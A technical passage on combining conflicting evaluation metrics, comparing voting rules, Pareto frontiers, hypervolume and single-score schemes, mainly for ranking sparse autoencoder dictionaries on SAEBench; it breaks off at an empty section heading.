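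Colombo and colleagues simulated 20 systems with a known correct order on 20 tasks, then reversed the order on some tasks. Depending on the setting, reversing two to five tasks was enough to push the error from ranking by mean score above 0.75, where 0 is the correct ranking and 1 is its exact reverse. Two-step Borda reached that error only when 10 or 11 tasks were reversed.

Much of that difference comes from how the simulation generated its data. On an honest task, each system's expected score was higher than the next one's by an amount between 0 and 1, depending on the setting. On a reversed task, the gap was always 1 in the other direction. If the honest gap is 0.2, four reversed tasks contribute a total gap of 4 against 3.2 from the other 16, so the ranking by mean score reverses. A voting rule ignores the size of the gaps and counts 16 tasks against 4. The simulation shows that voting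 protects against a few misleading tasks with exaggerated differences. It does not test cases where the large differences are real, as when a dictionary fails completely on one metric.

Among these studies, only Lanctot and colleagues test accuracy on real-world data. They used records of 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, and treated each game as a vote that ranks its players. In each of 50 random splits, they ranked the players from about 28,000 games and checked how well that ranking predicted the order of finish in the other 3,000. Copeland had the lowest error. Approval voting, which here counts how often a player finishes in the top two or three, also beat Elo, the rating system used in chess. Borda was significantly worse than Elo.

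This is better evidence because the future games don't depend on the rule. But each vote covered only 7 of 52,958 players, and players averaged about four games each, whereas a metric suite scores every dictionary on every metric. The result therefore doesn't justify preferring Copeland for dictionaries, but the method would transfer. A lab could use some downstream tasks to rank dictionaries under several rules, then see which ranking best predicts results on the remaining tasks.

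To test the effect of extra entries, Rofin and colleagues started with two randomly chosen systems, added the others one by one, and counted how often the order of the first two changed. Over 50 runs on GLUE, it changed an average of 8.0 times under Borda, 9.1 under Dowdall and 2.8 under Copeland, and never under the mean.

This weakness affects MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into vectors. Gordienko and colleagues report that its leaderboard ranks entries by Borda count. Some voting rules limit one form of the problem, in which near-copies of an entry change the result. Lanctot and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries, which give each entry a probability instead of a position. The method uses the majority margins between entries to choose probabilities that no other set would beat on average.

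In the four-dictionary example, A, B and C would each get a probability of one third and D would get zero, however many copies of D the lab added. X, the dominated dictionary that the Smith set included, also gets zero. To get a full ranking, the lab removes the dictionaries with positive probabilities and repeats the calculation on the rest. A, B and C would still share first place, so the method shows that the metrics conflict over these three but doesn't rank them against each other.

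Borda looks better when the threat is a developer who trains a model on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates, for each model on two benchmarks, the smallest number of tasks that a developer would have to train on to put that model first. It assumes that this training lifts the model to the top on those tasks and changes nothing else. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median model needed 22 tasks under mean win rate, which is equivalent to Borda, 13 under the mean, and 12 under both the median and pairwise majority. On MMLU, with 57 subjects, the median model needed 44.5 under mean win rate and 16 under the mean.

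Majority voting is easier to game because coming first on half of the tasks is enough. If a model comes first on 12 of 24, no rival can beat it on a majority. Under mean win rate, the model must match the win rate of a leader that already beats most of its rivals on most tasks, so it can't have many poor results.

The study also proves that, under Borda, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is computationally hard in general. This would give little protection to a suite of eight metrics, which has only 256 subsets to check. The calculation also assumes a fixed list of competitors. Borda is the rule that best resists manipulation by training on selected tasks, but a developer who can submit extra entries can still influence the ranking, as the copies of D showed.

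None of these tests identifies the right rule for a leaderboard. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct ranking to compare the results with. Re-ranking can show that a claimed winner depends on the rule, and a claim is safer when different rules agree. But rules can also agree because the scores share a flaw, which re-ranking cannot reveal.

### Conflicting metrics for attribution methods

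The closest precedent in interpretability concerns attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input, such as a pixel, contributed to a model's output. As with dictionaries, nobody has a list of correct explanations to check them against. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 methods using 20 metrics on images, 3D volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. It uses three datasets and three model architectures for each kind of data. Its benchmark, LATEC, covers 7,560 combinations and contains about 378,000 scores.

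They sorted the metrics into three groups. Eleven measure faithfulness (whether the explanation matches what the model does), six measure robustness (whether the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly), and three measure complexity (whether the explanation is concise). They then tested whether the metrics in each group agreed about a method's rank more than random rankings would. On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for three methods, including Expected Gradients, but in only about 27% of cases for four others. The test would report agreement about 10% of the time by chance.

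Because the raw scores have different scales and some are extremely skewed, Klein and colleagues proposed a rank-based scheme. They take the median score for each metric, dataset and model, average these medians for each kind of data, and rank the methods separately on each metric. They then report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks. A large standard deviation indicates that the metrics conflict.

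On 3D volumes, the six robustness metrics gave layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through the network, ranks of 1, 2, 14, 17, 17 and 17. Its mean rank of 11.3 makes it look mediocre, but no metric ranked it near the middle. The standard deviation of its ranks was 7.0, the highest for any method in that group.

But the scheme does not correct for metrics that measure nearly the same thing. LRP's three lowest ranks came from three versions of one measure, relative stability, which compare changes in the explanation with changes in the input, the output and the model's internal representation, respectively. The three versions agree closely on nearly every method, and they make up half the votes on robustness. On images, Expected Gradients has the best mean rank for robustness, and Guided Backpropagation is seventh. If the three versions were averaged into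 one vote, Expected Gradients would still come first, but Guided Backpropagation would rise to second.

Agreement between metrics can also mislead. The three complexity metrics produced rankings that almost never conflicted on images, but Klein and colleagues doubt those rankings. All three metrics treat every pixel separately, so they favor methods that highlight a few scattered pixels over methods that highlight one compact region, which a person would usually find easier to understand. A low standard deviation among these metrics therefore probably reflects a shared mistake.

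Klein and colleagues do not merge the three groups of metrics into an overall ranking. They recommend Expected Gradients as a starting point because it does consistently well on faithfulness and robustness, although it ranks last of the 17 methods on all three complexity metrics for images. They justify giving complexity little weight by inspecting the explanations, not by applying an aggregation rule. They found that rankings usually carried over between datasets and model architectures but changed substantially between images, volumes and point clouds. Someone ranking dictionaries would therefore need to check whether an order found on one layer or language model holds on another before averaging over them.

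## How sparse autoencoder architectures rank on eight metrics at once

SAEBench makes that kind of check possible for dictionaries, because Karvonen and colleagues trained the same seven architectures on two language models and scored them on the same metrics. Most of the architectures differ in how they keep latents off. Besides the basic ReLU design, they include TopK, which limits the number of active latents, and BatchTopK, which applies that limit to a whole batch of tokens so that some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. Gated separates deciding whether a latent is on from calculating its strength, and p-anneal changes the shape of the sparsity penalty during training. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, in which a small set of latents has to reconstruct the activation vector before larger sets add detail.

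Each architecture comes in three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values from 20 to 640. The dictionaries were trained on one middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of the much smaller Pythia-160M. They were all trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in the data can't explain differences in the scores. Running all eight metrics on one dictionary takes just under two hours on a single graphics card.

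### The metrics and their families

The eight metrics are loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR, feature absorption, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and unlearning.

The absorption metric measures feature absorption in first-letter latents such as "starts with S". For each first letter, the tester trains a probe on the language model's activations to get a reference direction, then finds the latents that best track that letter. On each token the probe classifies correctly, the tester checks whether those latents fully account for the activation along the reference direction. If they don't, the token's score is the share that other latents supply. Karvonen and colleagues average these scores over the vocabulary and report 1 minus the average, so higher is better.

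TPP tests whether a dictionary keeps different concepts in different latents. The tester trains one probe per class, for example one for dentists and one for attorneys, then zeroes the 20 latents most closely tied to one class and measures how much each probe's accuracy drops. The score is the average drop for the targeted class minus the average drop for the others. If zeroing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.20 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.02 on average, the dentist class contributes 0.18.

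For unlearning, the tester tries to make the language model forget dangerous biology while keeping its other knowledge. The tester takes latents that are active on biology text but rarely on ordinary text, and sets them to large negative values whenever they activate. They try 16 settings, discard any that lower accuracy on unrelated questions below 0.99, and report the lowest accuracy on the biology questions among the rest.

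Karvonen and colleagues sort the metrics into four families. They leave RAVEL out of this grouping but later call it a disentanglement metric, so the table lists it in that family.

| Metric | Family | L0 with the best scores | Matryoshka best at L0 of 40–200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | reconstruction | high | no |
| Automated interpretability | interpretability | low | no |
| Sparse probing | concept detection | moderate | yes |
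| Feature absorption | concept detection | high | yes |
| SCR | disentanglement | moderate | yes |
| TPP | disentanglement | above 400 | yes |
| RAVEL | disentanglement | above 400 | yes |
| Unlearning | disentanglement | none given | no |

SCR and TPP both zero a few latents and measure the effect on a probe, yet their best L0 values are far apart. The suspected reason RAVEL scores are best at high L0 is that extreme sparsity packs several concepts into each active latent. This could also apply to TPP, but it doesn't explain why SCR differs.

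### Where the orders conflict

When L0 is below 100, the architectures differ clearly on loss recovered. From best to worst, they are BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal and ReLU. When L0 is between 100 and 500, most of the gaps close, and only p-anneal and ReLU still lag behind.

The architectures rank quite differently on the other metrics. Matryoshka, fifth on loss recovered, has the best scores on five of the eight metrics when L0 is between 40 and 200, but above 200 it is often no better than the others. P-anneal consistently beats Gated on absorption, despite doing worse on loss recovered. ReLU is worst on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But at an L0 above 200, the widest ReLU dictionaries have the best sparse probing scores when the probe is limited to one latent.

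These rankings come from the widest dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, and some don't hold in other settings. Matryoshka's lead on SCR disappears on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics poorly. The metrics also conflict as dictionaries grow from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improve for every architecture, but absorption gets worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR gets worse for most. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar split in Gemma Scope, a set of Google dictionaries with up to a million latents, where loss recovered and automated interpretability improved with width while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse.

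Better training can also change an architecture's rank. In the beta version of SAEBench, ReLU dictionaries had less absorption than the newer designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved their ReLU training, ReLU had the most absorption of any architecture. They think the early result was an artifact of dead latents, which never activate.

### The case against a total score

Karvonen and colleagues reject a total score because users' needs differ, the metrics differ in scale and noise, and any weights would be arbitrary. Differing needs rule out a single total for everybody, but not a separate total for each stated use. Voting methods, which use only each metric's ranking of the architectures, avoid the scale problem but can make the noise problem worse. Sparse probing scores, for example, vary little across architectures, widths and L0 values, so ranking them turns tiny differences into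 whole places. The objection to arbitrary weights is sound, but it applies to any summary of the eight metrics, including their own. They say that an L0 of 50 to 150 "strikes a reasonable balance between our various metrics", which requires some view of how much a loss on one metric matters against a gain on another. They also suggest that a wide Matryoshka dictionary in this range may do well across many tasks.

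In a LessWrong comment on Karvonen and colleagues' announcement of the beta version, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea quoted the passage that rejects a single number. He asked whether automated AI researchers could use the metrics as proxies to find Pareto improvements, meaning new designs that dominate the old ones. He also wondered whether adding metrics would help, as adding unit tests seems to help when models write code. Adam Karvonen replied that dictionaries could be a good early target for automated research because they are cheap. Six dictionaries of 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, one at each of six L0 values, cost about one dollar.

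Such a search could accept a new design only if it is a Pareto improvement, a rule that needs no weights. But if the new design is exactly as good as the old one, and their scores differ only by noise that is independent across metrics, it will still beat the old design on all eight metrics once in $2^8 = 256$ tries on average. At a dollar per try, a few hundred dollars of training would probably produce a spurious improvement. Adding a ninth metric would double the number of tries, which supports Cirstea's suggestion, but it would also give real improvements another chance to fail. Matryoshka itself would fail this test against BatchTopK because it does slightly worse on loss recovered.

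### "Best on five of eight" as a vote

Counting first places is the plurality rule, which does not always identify a pairwise majority winner. It does here, because Matryoshka has the best score on five of the eight metrics at an L0 of 40 to 200 and so beats each rival on at least five. ReLU is the majority loser, because every other architecture beats it on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. The other five architectures are in between, and Karvonen and colleagues say it is often difficult to tell them apart on these metrics.

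Matryoshka's majority of first places depends on sparse probing, the metric on which the architectures are hardest to separate. A heading in the March 2025 update to Karvonen and colleagues' post claims that Matryoshka is best on five of eight metrics, but the text below lists it as best on four (TPP, SCR, RAVEL and absorption) and only "near best" on sparse probing. The L0 range there is slightly different, 20 to 200, which might explain the discrepancy. With four first places, Matryoshka would tie with a rival that won the other four metrics.

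The result also depends on which metrics are in the suite. Disentanglement has four of the eight votes, concept detection has two, and reconstruction and interpretability have one each. Suppose that each family gets a quarter of the total weight and divides it equally among its metrics. The weight of the metrics on which Matryoshka comes first changes as follows:

| Weighting | First on five metrics | First on four (without sparse probing) |
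|---|---|---|
| One vote per metric | 62.5% | 50% |
| One vote per family | 43.75% | 31.25% |

Under family weights, Matryoshka's first places no longer guarantee that it beats every rival by majority. It might still do so, because it can beat a given rival on a metric without coming first on it. ReLU's last place is safer because every other architecture beats it on the same five metrics, which carry 62.5% of the votes when each metric counts once and 56.25% under family weights.

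Weighting the families equally isn't obviously fairer. Three of the four disentanglement metrics test editing with different data and interventions, and SCR and TPP do best at different L0 values, so they aren't duplicates the way normalized MSE and explained variance are. But someone who wants to read latents has no reason to give editing half the votes. Voting also ignores margins, which here favor Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical architectures lead by 30–40% on SCR and absorption, while Matryoshka's deficit on reconstruction is slight. A sum with moderate weights on both would probably put it first too.

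### Curves instead of a ranking

SAEBench advises anyone who proposes a new method to train several dictionaries at L0 values from 20 to 200, train comparable baselines over the same range, and compare them on each target metric. Plotting each metric against L0 then gives one curve per method. The curves matter because many metrics change with L0. If a lab compared a new dictionary at an L0 of 150 with an old one at 60, the new one would probably score higher on RAVEL even if the two methods were equally good and both dictionaries lay on the same curve.

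The curves also help because only the TopK variants let the designer set L0 exactly. The others only get close to their target, so single dictionaries chosen for comparison would rarely have the same L0.

If a method's curve is above its rivals' across the whole range of a chart, the method has advanced the Pareto frontier for L0 and that chart's metric. When curves cross, as they do for Matryoshka at an L0 of about 200, the winner depends on the range chosen. The ends of a frontier can also be useless in practice. The charts include a baseline from principal component analysis, a standard method that rewrites an activation vector using as many directions as the vector has dimensions. It reconstructs Gemma-2-2B's activations perfectly but has an L0 of about 2,300. Nothing sparser reconstructs perfectly, so the baseline stays on the frontier for L0 and fidelity even though it is not sparse.

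A different method may do best on each of the eight metrics. A lab could combine the metrics without weighting them by finding which dictionaries are on the frontier for all eight at once.

### How many dictionaries reach the frontier

If the metrics are unrelated, nearly all of them do. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) gives results that lead to an exact calculation. Let $F_m(n)$ be the expected number of undominated dictionaries among $n$ when there are $m$ independent metrics without ties. With one metric, only the best dictionary is undominated, so $F_1(n) = 1$. Each additional metric follows from the one before:

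$$F_{m+1}(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{F_m(i)}{i}$$

This follows from sorting the dictionaries from best to worst on the new metric. The $i$-th dictionary is dominated only if one of the $i - 1$ dictionaries ahead of it also beats it on all $m$ other metrics. Among any $i$ dictionaries, an average of $F_m(i)$ are undominated on those other metrics, so the $i$-th is undominated with probability $F_m(i)/i$. Summing these probabilities gives the expected size of the frontier. For seven dictionaries and two metrics, the sum is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/7 = 2.59$.

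| Independent metrics | Expected number of seven dictionaries on the frontier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.59 |
| 3 | 4.12 |
| 4 | 5.26 |
| 5 | 6.01 |
| 8 | 6.85 |

With eight metrics, the comparison eliminates 0.15 dictionaries on average. In each of the 21 pairs, there is a 1-in-128 chance that one dictionary dominates the other, so all seven are on the frontier at least 83% of the time, and the comparison then gives no information about their order.

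Comparing more dictionaries doesn't help much. SAEBench has 42 for each combination of width and language model (seven architectures at six L0 values). With eight independent metrics, at least 35 of those 42 would be undominated on average. Ilienko and Jin (2026) proved in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that, as the number of items grows, the expected number of dominated items falls towards zero if the number of metrics exceeds about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of the number of items. For seven items, this threshold is 5.6 metrics. The theorem is about very large numbers of items, so it is only a rough guide here, but eight metrics are well above the threshold. Rescaling the metrics would make no difference, since dominance depends only on order.

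The expected frontier of 6.85 dictionaries assumes that the eight metrics are independent. If metrics agree, a dictionary that wins on one tends to win on the others, which makes dominance more common. If all eight gave the same ranking, only one dictionary would be on the frontier. If the metrics within each of SAEBench's four families agreed perfectly and the families were unrelated, the eight metrics would behave like four, and the expected frontier would be 5.26 dictionaries. Conflict between metrics makes the frontier larger. If two metrics rank the dictionaries in exactly opposite orders, every dictionary is on the frontier, however many other metrics there are.

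Experiments on artificial optimization problems show the same pattern. In *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026), the number of undominated solutions fell as the correlation between the objectives rose. *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (2012) also counted how many undominated solutions were best under some set of weights. At a correlation of 0.9, hardly any were like dictionary M, which was undominated but not the best under any weights. Weighted sums therefore miss the fewest undominated options when there are few metrics and they mostly agree, which is also when choosing is easiest for a lab.

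Chanin reports an average agreement of 0.08 between metrics across dictionaries that are variants of one recipe. This is close to independence, though an average can hide pairs of metrics that agree strongly and pairs that conflict.

### Interpretability and steering

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* is the largest direct test of one such pair. It compares automated interpretability with steering, a downstream task that isn't in SAEBench, across 90 SAEs. Steering adds one latent's direction to a language model's activations while it writes, to push the text towards the latent's concept. A language model then gives the text three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is another composite index, the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero.

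The 90 dictionaries cover five architectures (BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK), six L0 values from about 50 to 820, and three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B). The study measures agreement between interpretability and steering performance with Kendall's tau, the share of dictionary pairs that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau over all 90 dictionaries was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable dictionary in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated metrics.

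| Comparison | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| All 90 dictionaries | 0.298 |
| Same language model (average of three) | 0.327 |
| Same architecture (average of five) | 0.257 |
| Same L0 (average of six) | 0.165 |
| L0 of about 50 | 0.543 |
| L0 of about 520 | −0.219 |

The result at the same L0 is closest to what a lab needs when it compares recipes, but its confidence interval, −0.029 to 0.359, includes zero. Only the sparsest group, with an L0 of about 50, shows agreement clearly better than chance.

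These averages also mix comparisons within a language model with comparisons across models. Each L0 group contains five architectures on each of three language models, which makes 105 pairs, and 75 of them compare dictionaries trained on different models. The same is true of 2,700 of the 4,005 pairs in the overall figure. Nobody chooses between dictionaries trained on different models, and a lab choosing an architecture for one model at one L0 would have only ten pairs to go on.

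The study then steers with only the latents that most change the model's next-token predictions when amplified. This raised the steering score by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, although scores remained low, at 0.29 to 0.40 out of a maximum of 2. Interpretability was almost unrelated to the gain from selection (tau = −0.069), which the study treats as evidence that the gap between interpretability and utility widens for the most useful latents. But the gain is measured as a percentage of the same dictionary's score before selection, so a dictionary that started low has more room to gain. A more interpretable dictionary could steer better after selection and still show a smaller gain.

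Coverage is also limited, since all the dictionaries have 16,000 latents, each language model contributes one layer, and Matryoshka is absent. The steering score for each dictionary rests on 100 latents and ten instructions, half of which are used only to choose the steering strength. Noise from so little data would pull tau towards zero, so the true agreement may be stronger than 0.298. Even so, a lab that used interpretability scores to predict steering scores would put many pairs of dictionaries in the wrong order, and the two metrics differ enough that dropping one would change a ranking.

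### Turning a frontier into one number

A lab that compares recipes instead of single dictionaries has a set of dictionaries for each recipe, for example one at each L0. Researchers in multi-objective optimization, who often compare such sets, use a measure called hypervolume. According to *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), it is the most popular measure of its kind. Li and Yao (2017), in *Dominance Move*, define it as the volume of the space between the set and a chosen reference point. When higher scores are better, the reference point $r$ has a low score on every metric, and a set $P$ of dictionaries with $m$ metrics has the hypervolume

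$$HV(P) = \text{volume of } \bigcup_{p \in P} [r_1, p_1] \times \dots \times [r_m, p_m]$$

With two metrics, each dictionary covers a rectangle whose opposite corners are the reference point and the dictionary's scores. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, and larger is better. If one set of dictionaries Pareto-dominates another, it also has the larger hypervolume, as long as its dictionaries score above the reference point.

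The hypervolume of a single dictionary is the product of its scores, each measured from the reference point, so it gives the same order as a geometric mean with equal weights. As with the geometric mean, the units don't matter, but someone has to choose the zero points.

In a made-up example, recipe P produces two dictionaries, one with a loss recovered of 0.99 and an explanation score of 0.70, and the other with 0.90 and 0.88. Recipe Q produces one dictionary, with 0.96 and 0.82. No dictionary dominates another. One reasonable reference point is 0 for loss recovered and 0.50 for explanation, which is the score from guessing on a balanced test. P then covers an area of 0.360 and Q covers 0.307, so P ranks higher.

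*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes another option, the convention of placing the reference point below the worst scores on the frontier by a tenth of the range on each metric. Here that puts the reference point at 0.891 and 0.682. Q now covers 0.0095 and P only 0.0034, so Q ranks clearly higher.

The result changes because a nearby reference point leaves the extreme dictionaries with thin rectangles. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) recommends a distant reference point to users who want extreme solutions, and notes that hypervolume otherwise favors "knee" points, where a small gain on one metric would mean a large loss on another. In an example from Li and Yao, where lower metric scores are better, one set has the larger hypervolume (44 to 40) with one reference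 point and the smaller one (48 to 49) with another close by. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) notes that every such measure has built-in preferences, which users should know before choosing one.

The conventional reference point also depends on which dictionaries are in the comparison. A new dictionary with very good fidelity and a very poor explanation score could join the frontier, lower the reference point, and change the order of P and Q even though their scores stay the same. Min-max rescaling has the same problem. A fixed reference point avoids this if people agree on it in advance.

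Li and Yao's dominance move needs no reference point. It is the smallest total improvement that would give one set, for every dictionary in the other set, a dictionary at least as good on every metric. P would match Q if its second dictionary gained 0.06 in loss recovered. Q would match both of P's dictionaries if its only one gained 0.03 in loss recovered and 0.06 in explanation, a total of 0.09. P ranks higher because it needs less improvement. But the total adds gains in loss recovered to gains in explanation as if they were worth the same, so the lab again needs an exchange rate between its metrics.

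## Single scores built for dictionaries

Hypervolume and the dominance move both require deciding how to weigh one metric against another. Some scores designed for dictionaries fix this in advance. One group chose its weight so that the total would agree with SAEBench. Others measured the whole trade-off in one unit, either the language model's loss or bits. A recent framework derives its metrics from what dictionaries are used for.

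### A weighted sum fitted to another score

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) is meant to replace the automated interpretability score with something cheaper and more repeatable. That score relies on a language model as judge, and the judge's answers can vary between runs. CE-Bench needs a language model only once, to write the test material. GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects, and the two stories in each pair describe the same subject in opposite ways. In one pair about computers, one machine answers questions before people finish asking them, and the other cannot add two numbers.

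For each pair, the tester runs both stories through the language model and the SAE, then averages each latent's activation over the tokens of each story. If latent $i$ averages $v_i$ on the first story and $v'_i$ on the second, the two component scores are

$$C = \max_i |v_i - v'_i|, \qquad I = \max_i |(v_i + v'_i) - m_i|$$

where $m_i$ is the average of $v_i + v'_i$ over all 5,000 pairs. The contrastive score $C$ is large if some latent reacts very differently to the two stories, which suggests that the dictionary has a latent for whatever separates them. The independence score $I$ is large if some latent reacts to this subject much more or much less than to subjects in general. The final score is $C + I - \alpha S$, where $S$ is a sparsity term that grows with the number of active latents.

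Gulko and colleagues also apply min-max rescaling before taking each maximum. If they rescaled across the latents of one SAE, every maximum would equal 1 and all SAEs would tie, but the maxima in their worked example are 109 and 196. If they rescaled across SAEs, a dictionary's score would depend on which others were tested, as it did for A, B and C when D was added.

They checked three versions of the formula against SAEBench's automated interpretability scores for 48 SAEs. The Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical.

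| Formula | Pairs in the same order as SAEBench | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| $C + I$ | 70.12% | 0.55 |
| $C + I - S$ | 75.53% | 0.68 |
| $C + I - 0.25S$ | 77.30% | 0.71 |

The 48 SAEs form 1,128 pairs. The last formula orders 872 of them the same way SAEBench does, compared with 852 for a weight of 1 and 791 for no penalty. Random guessing would match about half.

Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 with a grid search they describe as non-exhaustive, and they reported agreement on the same 48 SAEs they used for the search. They had another 45 SAEs, but these had no public SAEBench scores to compare against. The 77.30% agreement therefore doesn't test the weight on new dictionaries. A single parameter leaves little room for overfitting, and most of the improvement was already there at a weight of 1, so the penalty itself would probably help on other dictionaries too.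 It is much less certain that the extra 20 pairs gained at 0.25 would carry over.

The sparsity penalty makes the agreement harder to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues had already found that dictionaries with lower L0 are often easier to explain, so a sparsity term should help predict their score whether or not the stories contribute anything. The comparison doesn't include sparsity alone, so it doesn't show how much the stories add. An index that combined CE-Bench's score with L0 would also count sparsity twice.

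A deeper problem is that fitting a composite to another metric does not produce the exchange rate that the theorems on weighted sums call for, such as how much extra L0 a user would accept for a clearer latent. The 0.25 is only the weight that best predicts a different score. The tuning treats CE-Bench as wrong on the 256 pairs where it disagrees with SAEBench, although the SAEBench score has its own flaws, such as a baseline of about 0.71 for a judge who always answers "no". A perfectly fitted CE-Bench would reproduce those flaws at lower cost.

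Gulko and colleagues left Matryoshka SAEs out of their comparison of architectures, explaining that they had no SAEBench scores for them to use as ground truth. They acknowledge that SAEBench identifies Matryoshka as the strongest design. TopK and p-anneal came first among the remaining six. Matryoshka does not lead on automated interpretability in SAEBench, so including it might not have changed the winner, but these results don't show whether the formula treats nested dictionaries as SAEBench does. They recommend using CE-Bench as a quick filter during development and reporting several metrics in a final evaluation.

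### Loss and bits as a common unit

In 2024 Gao and colleagues proposed explanation reconstruction, a score that puts fidelity and explanation quality on one scale without weighting them. The tester gets an explanation of each latent, then uses only the explanations to predict how strongly each latent activates on new text. The decoder turns these predicted activations into an activation vector, the language model runs on that vector, and the tester measures the model's loss.

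Suppose a language model's loss is 2.5. It rises to 2.9 when the model's activations are replaced with dictionary P's reconstructions, and to 4.5 when the latents used for reconstruction are simulated from P's explanations. For dictionary Q, the figures are 3.2 and 3.9. P reconstructs the activations better, but Q ranks first because its loss is lower when the latents are simulated. This score weights reconstruction errors and explanation errors by how much they raise the model's loss.

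Simulation also corrects a weakness in earlier explanation scores. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" has good recall but poor precision, because it also predicts many activations that don't happen. It still scored highly on an earlier automated interpretability metric. Under simulation, the false activations would be included in the reconstruction and could raise the loss. Simulation is also useful for latents that are active nearly all the time, which are trivial to explain if the test covers only whether they are active but much harder if it covers how strongly.

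The score leaves out sparsity, so it does not directly penalize an SAE with 500 active latents if its explanations predict them well. It also cannot distinguish a bad dictionary from a bad method of writing explanations. Average loss depends mostly on common text, so a latent for dangerous biology would hardly affect the score, even though a lab might have trained the dictionary to find such latents.

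Runtime is another obstacle. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that scoring an explanation by having a language model simulate a latent takes about 74 seconds for five examples, while asking the model which passages activate the latent takes about 4 seconds. SAEBench uses the faster kind of test.

The other common unit is the bit. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes MDL-SAEs, which apply the principle of minimum description length. Under this principle, the best dictionary gives the shortest message from which someone could recover the activation vector. Part of the message lists the active latents and their strengths, and the rest corrects the remaining error.

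A simple code with invented numbers shows where the exchange rate comes from. Naming one of 65,536 latents takes 16 bits. If its strength takes another 8, each active latent costs 24 bits, and an L0 of 80 costs 1,920. To correct the error, assume that it is random, follows a bell curve, and is equally large in each of the $d$ dimensions of the activation vector. Reducing the mean squared error from $e_1$ to $e_2$ then saves

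$$\frac{d}{2} \log_2 \frac{e_1}{e_2} \text{ bits}$$

Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so reducing the error from 0.20 to 0.18 saves about 175 bits, enough to encode seven more active latents. A dictionary with an L0 of 85 and an error of 0.18 therefore ranks above one with an L0 of 80 and an error of 0.20, but a dictionary with an L0 of 90 and an error of 0.18 does not.

Description length also rules out the infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues warn about, because naming one latent among so many takes as many bits as sending the activation vector. The bits for the dictionary matter much less at ordinary widths. At 8 bits per entry, 65,536 directions take about 1.2 billion bits, or 2.4 bits per token over the 500 million tokens SAEBench used for training.

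The weakness is that a short description isn't necessarily meaningful. The simple code above would give nearly the same description length to all four types of SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, although TopK recovered far more of the true features than the others. A code that uses shorter names for common latents might distinguish the four types somewhat, but it would still measure compression.

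Neither score has become standard. SAEBench's eight metrics include neither, although Ayonrinde is one of the suite's authors.

### Deriving the metrics from a purpose

Zhang and Wang object that researchers have kept adding SAE metrics without saying what the metrics are collectively for. They start from one use of a dictionary, explaining a language model's decision by assigning credit to individual units. Words don't work well as units. If we credit the word "Socrates" in a syllogism, the model might be responding to the name itself, the fact that it is a name, its role in the argument or its capital letter. Neurons have a similar problem because each mixes several concepts. Latents could work if each one stood for one concept and each concept had one latent. Zhang and Wang call such a set an atomic interpretable unit basis.

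Five criteria follow from this aim:

| Criterion | What it requires | How Zhang and Wang measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | no concept has two latents | share of latent pairs whose directions nearly coincide |
| Completeness | every concept has a latent | mean squared error |
| Monosemanticity | no latent mixes concepts | how well an explanation predicts the latent's activation |
| No dead units | every latent stands for something | share of latents that almost never activate |
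| Per-input sparsity | few latents are active at once | L0, and the number of latents that make up 75% or 95% of the total activation |

The first four come from the one-to-one match between latents and concepts. The fifth is included because a reader could not use an explanation with a thousand terms, even if each term were clear.

The criteria also show why no metric can determine the right dictionary width by itself. A dictionary with fewer latents than concepts has to omit or mix some concepts, while one with more has to leave some latents dead or give several latents the same concept. Nobody knows which case applies, because the number of concepts is unknown and changes with how finely people divide them.

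A stated purpose helps a lab choose metrics, but this one doesn't supply weights. Zhang and Wang consider all five criteria necessary, though not sufficient for every use. Taken literally, that rules out adding up the scores, because a lower error couldn't make up for mixed latents. It suggests a minimum standard for each criterion, but the framework doesn't set any. Its measure of completeness is also indirect, since a low error doesn't show that every concept has a latent.

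### Averaging over latents

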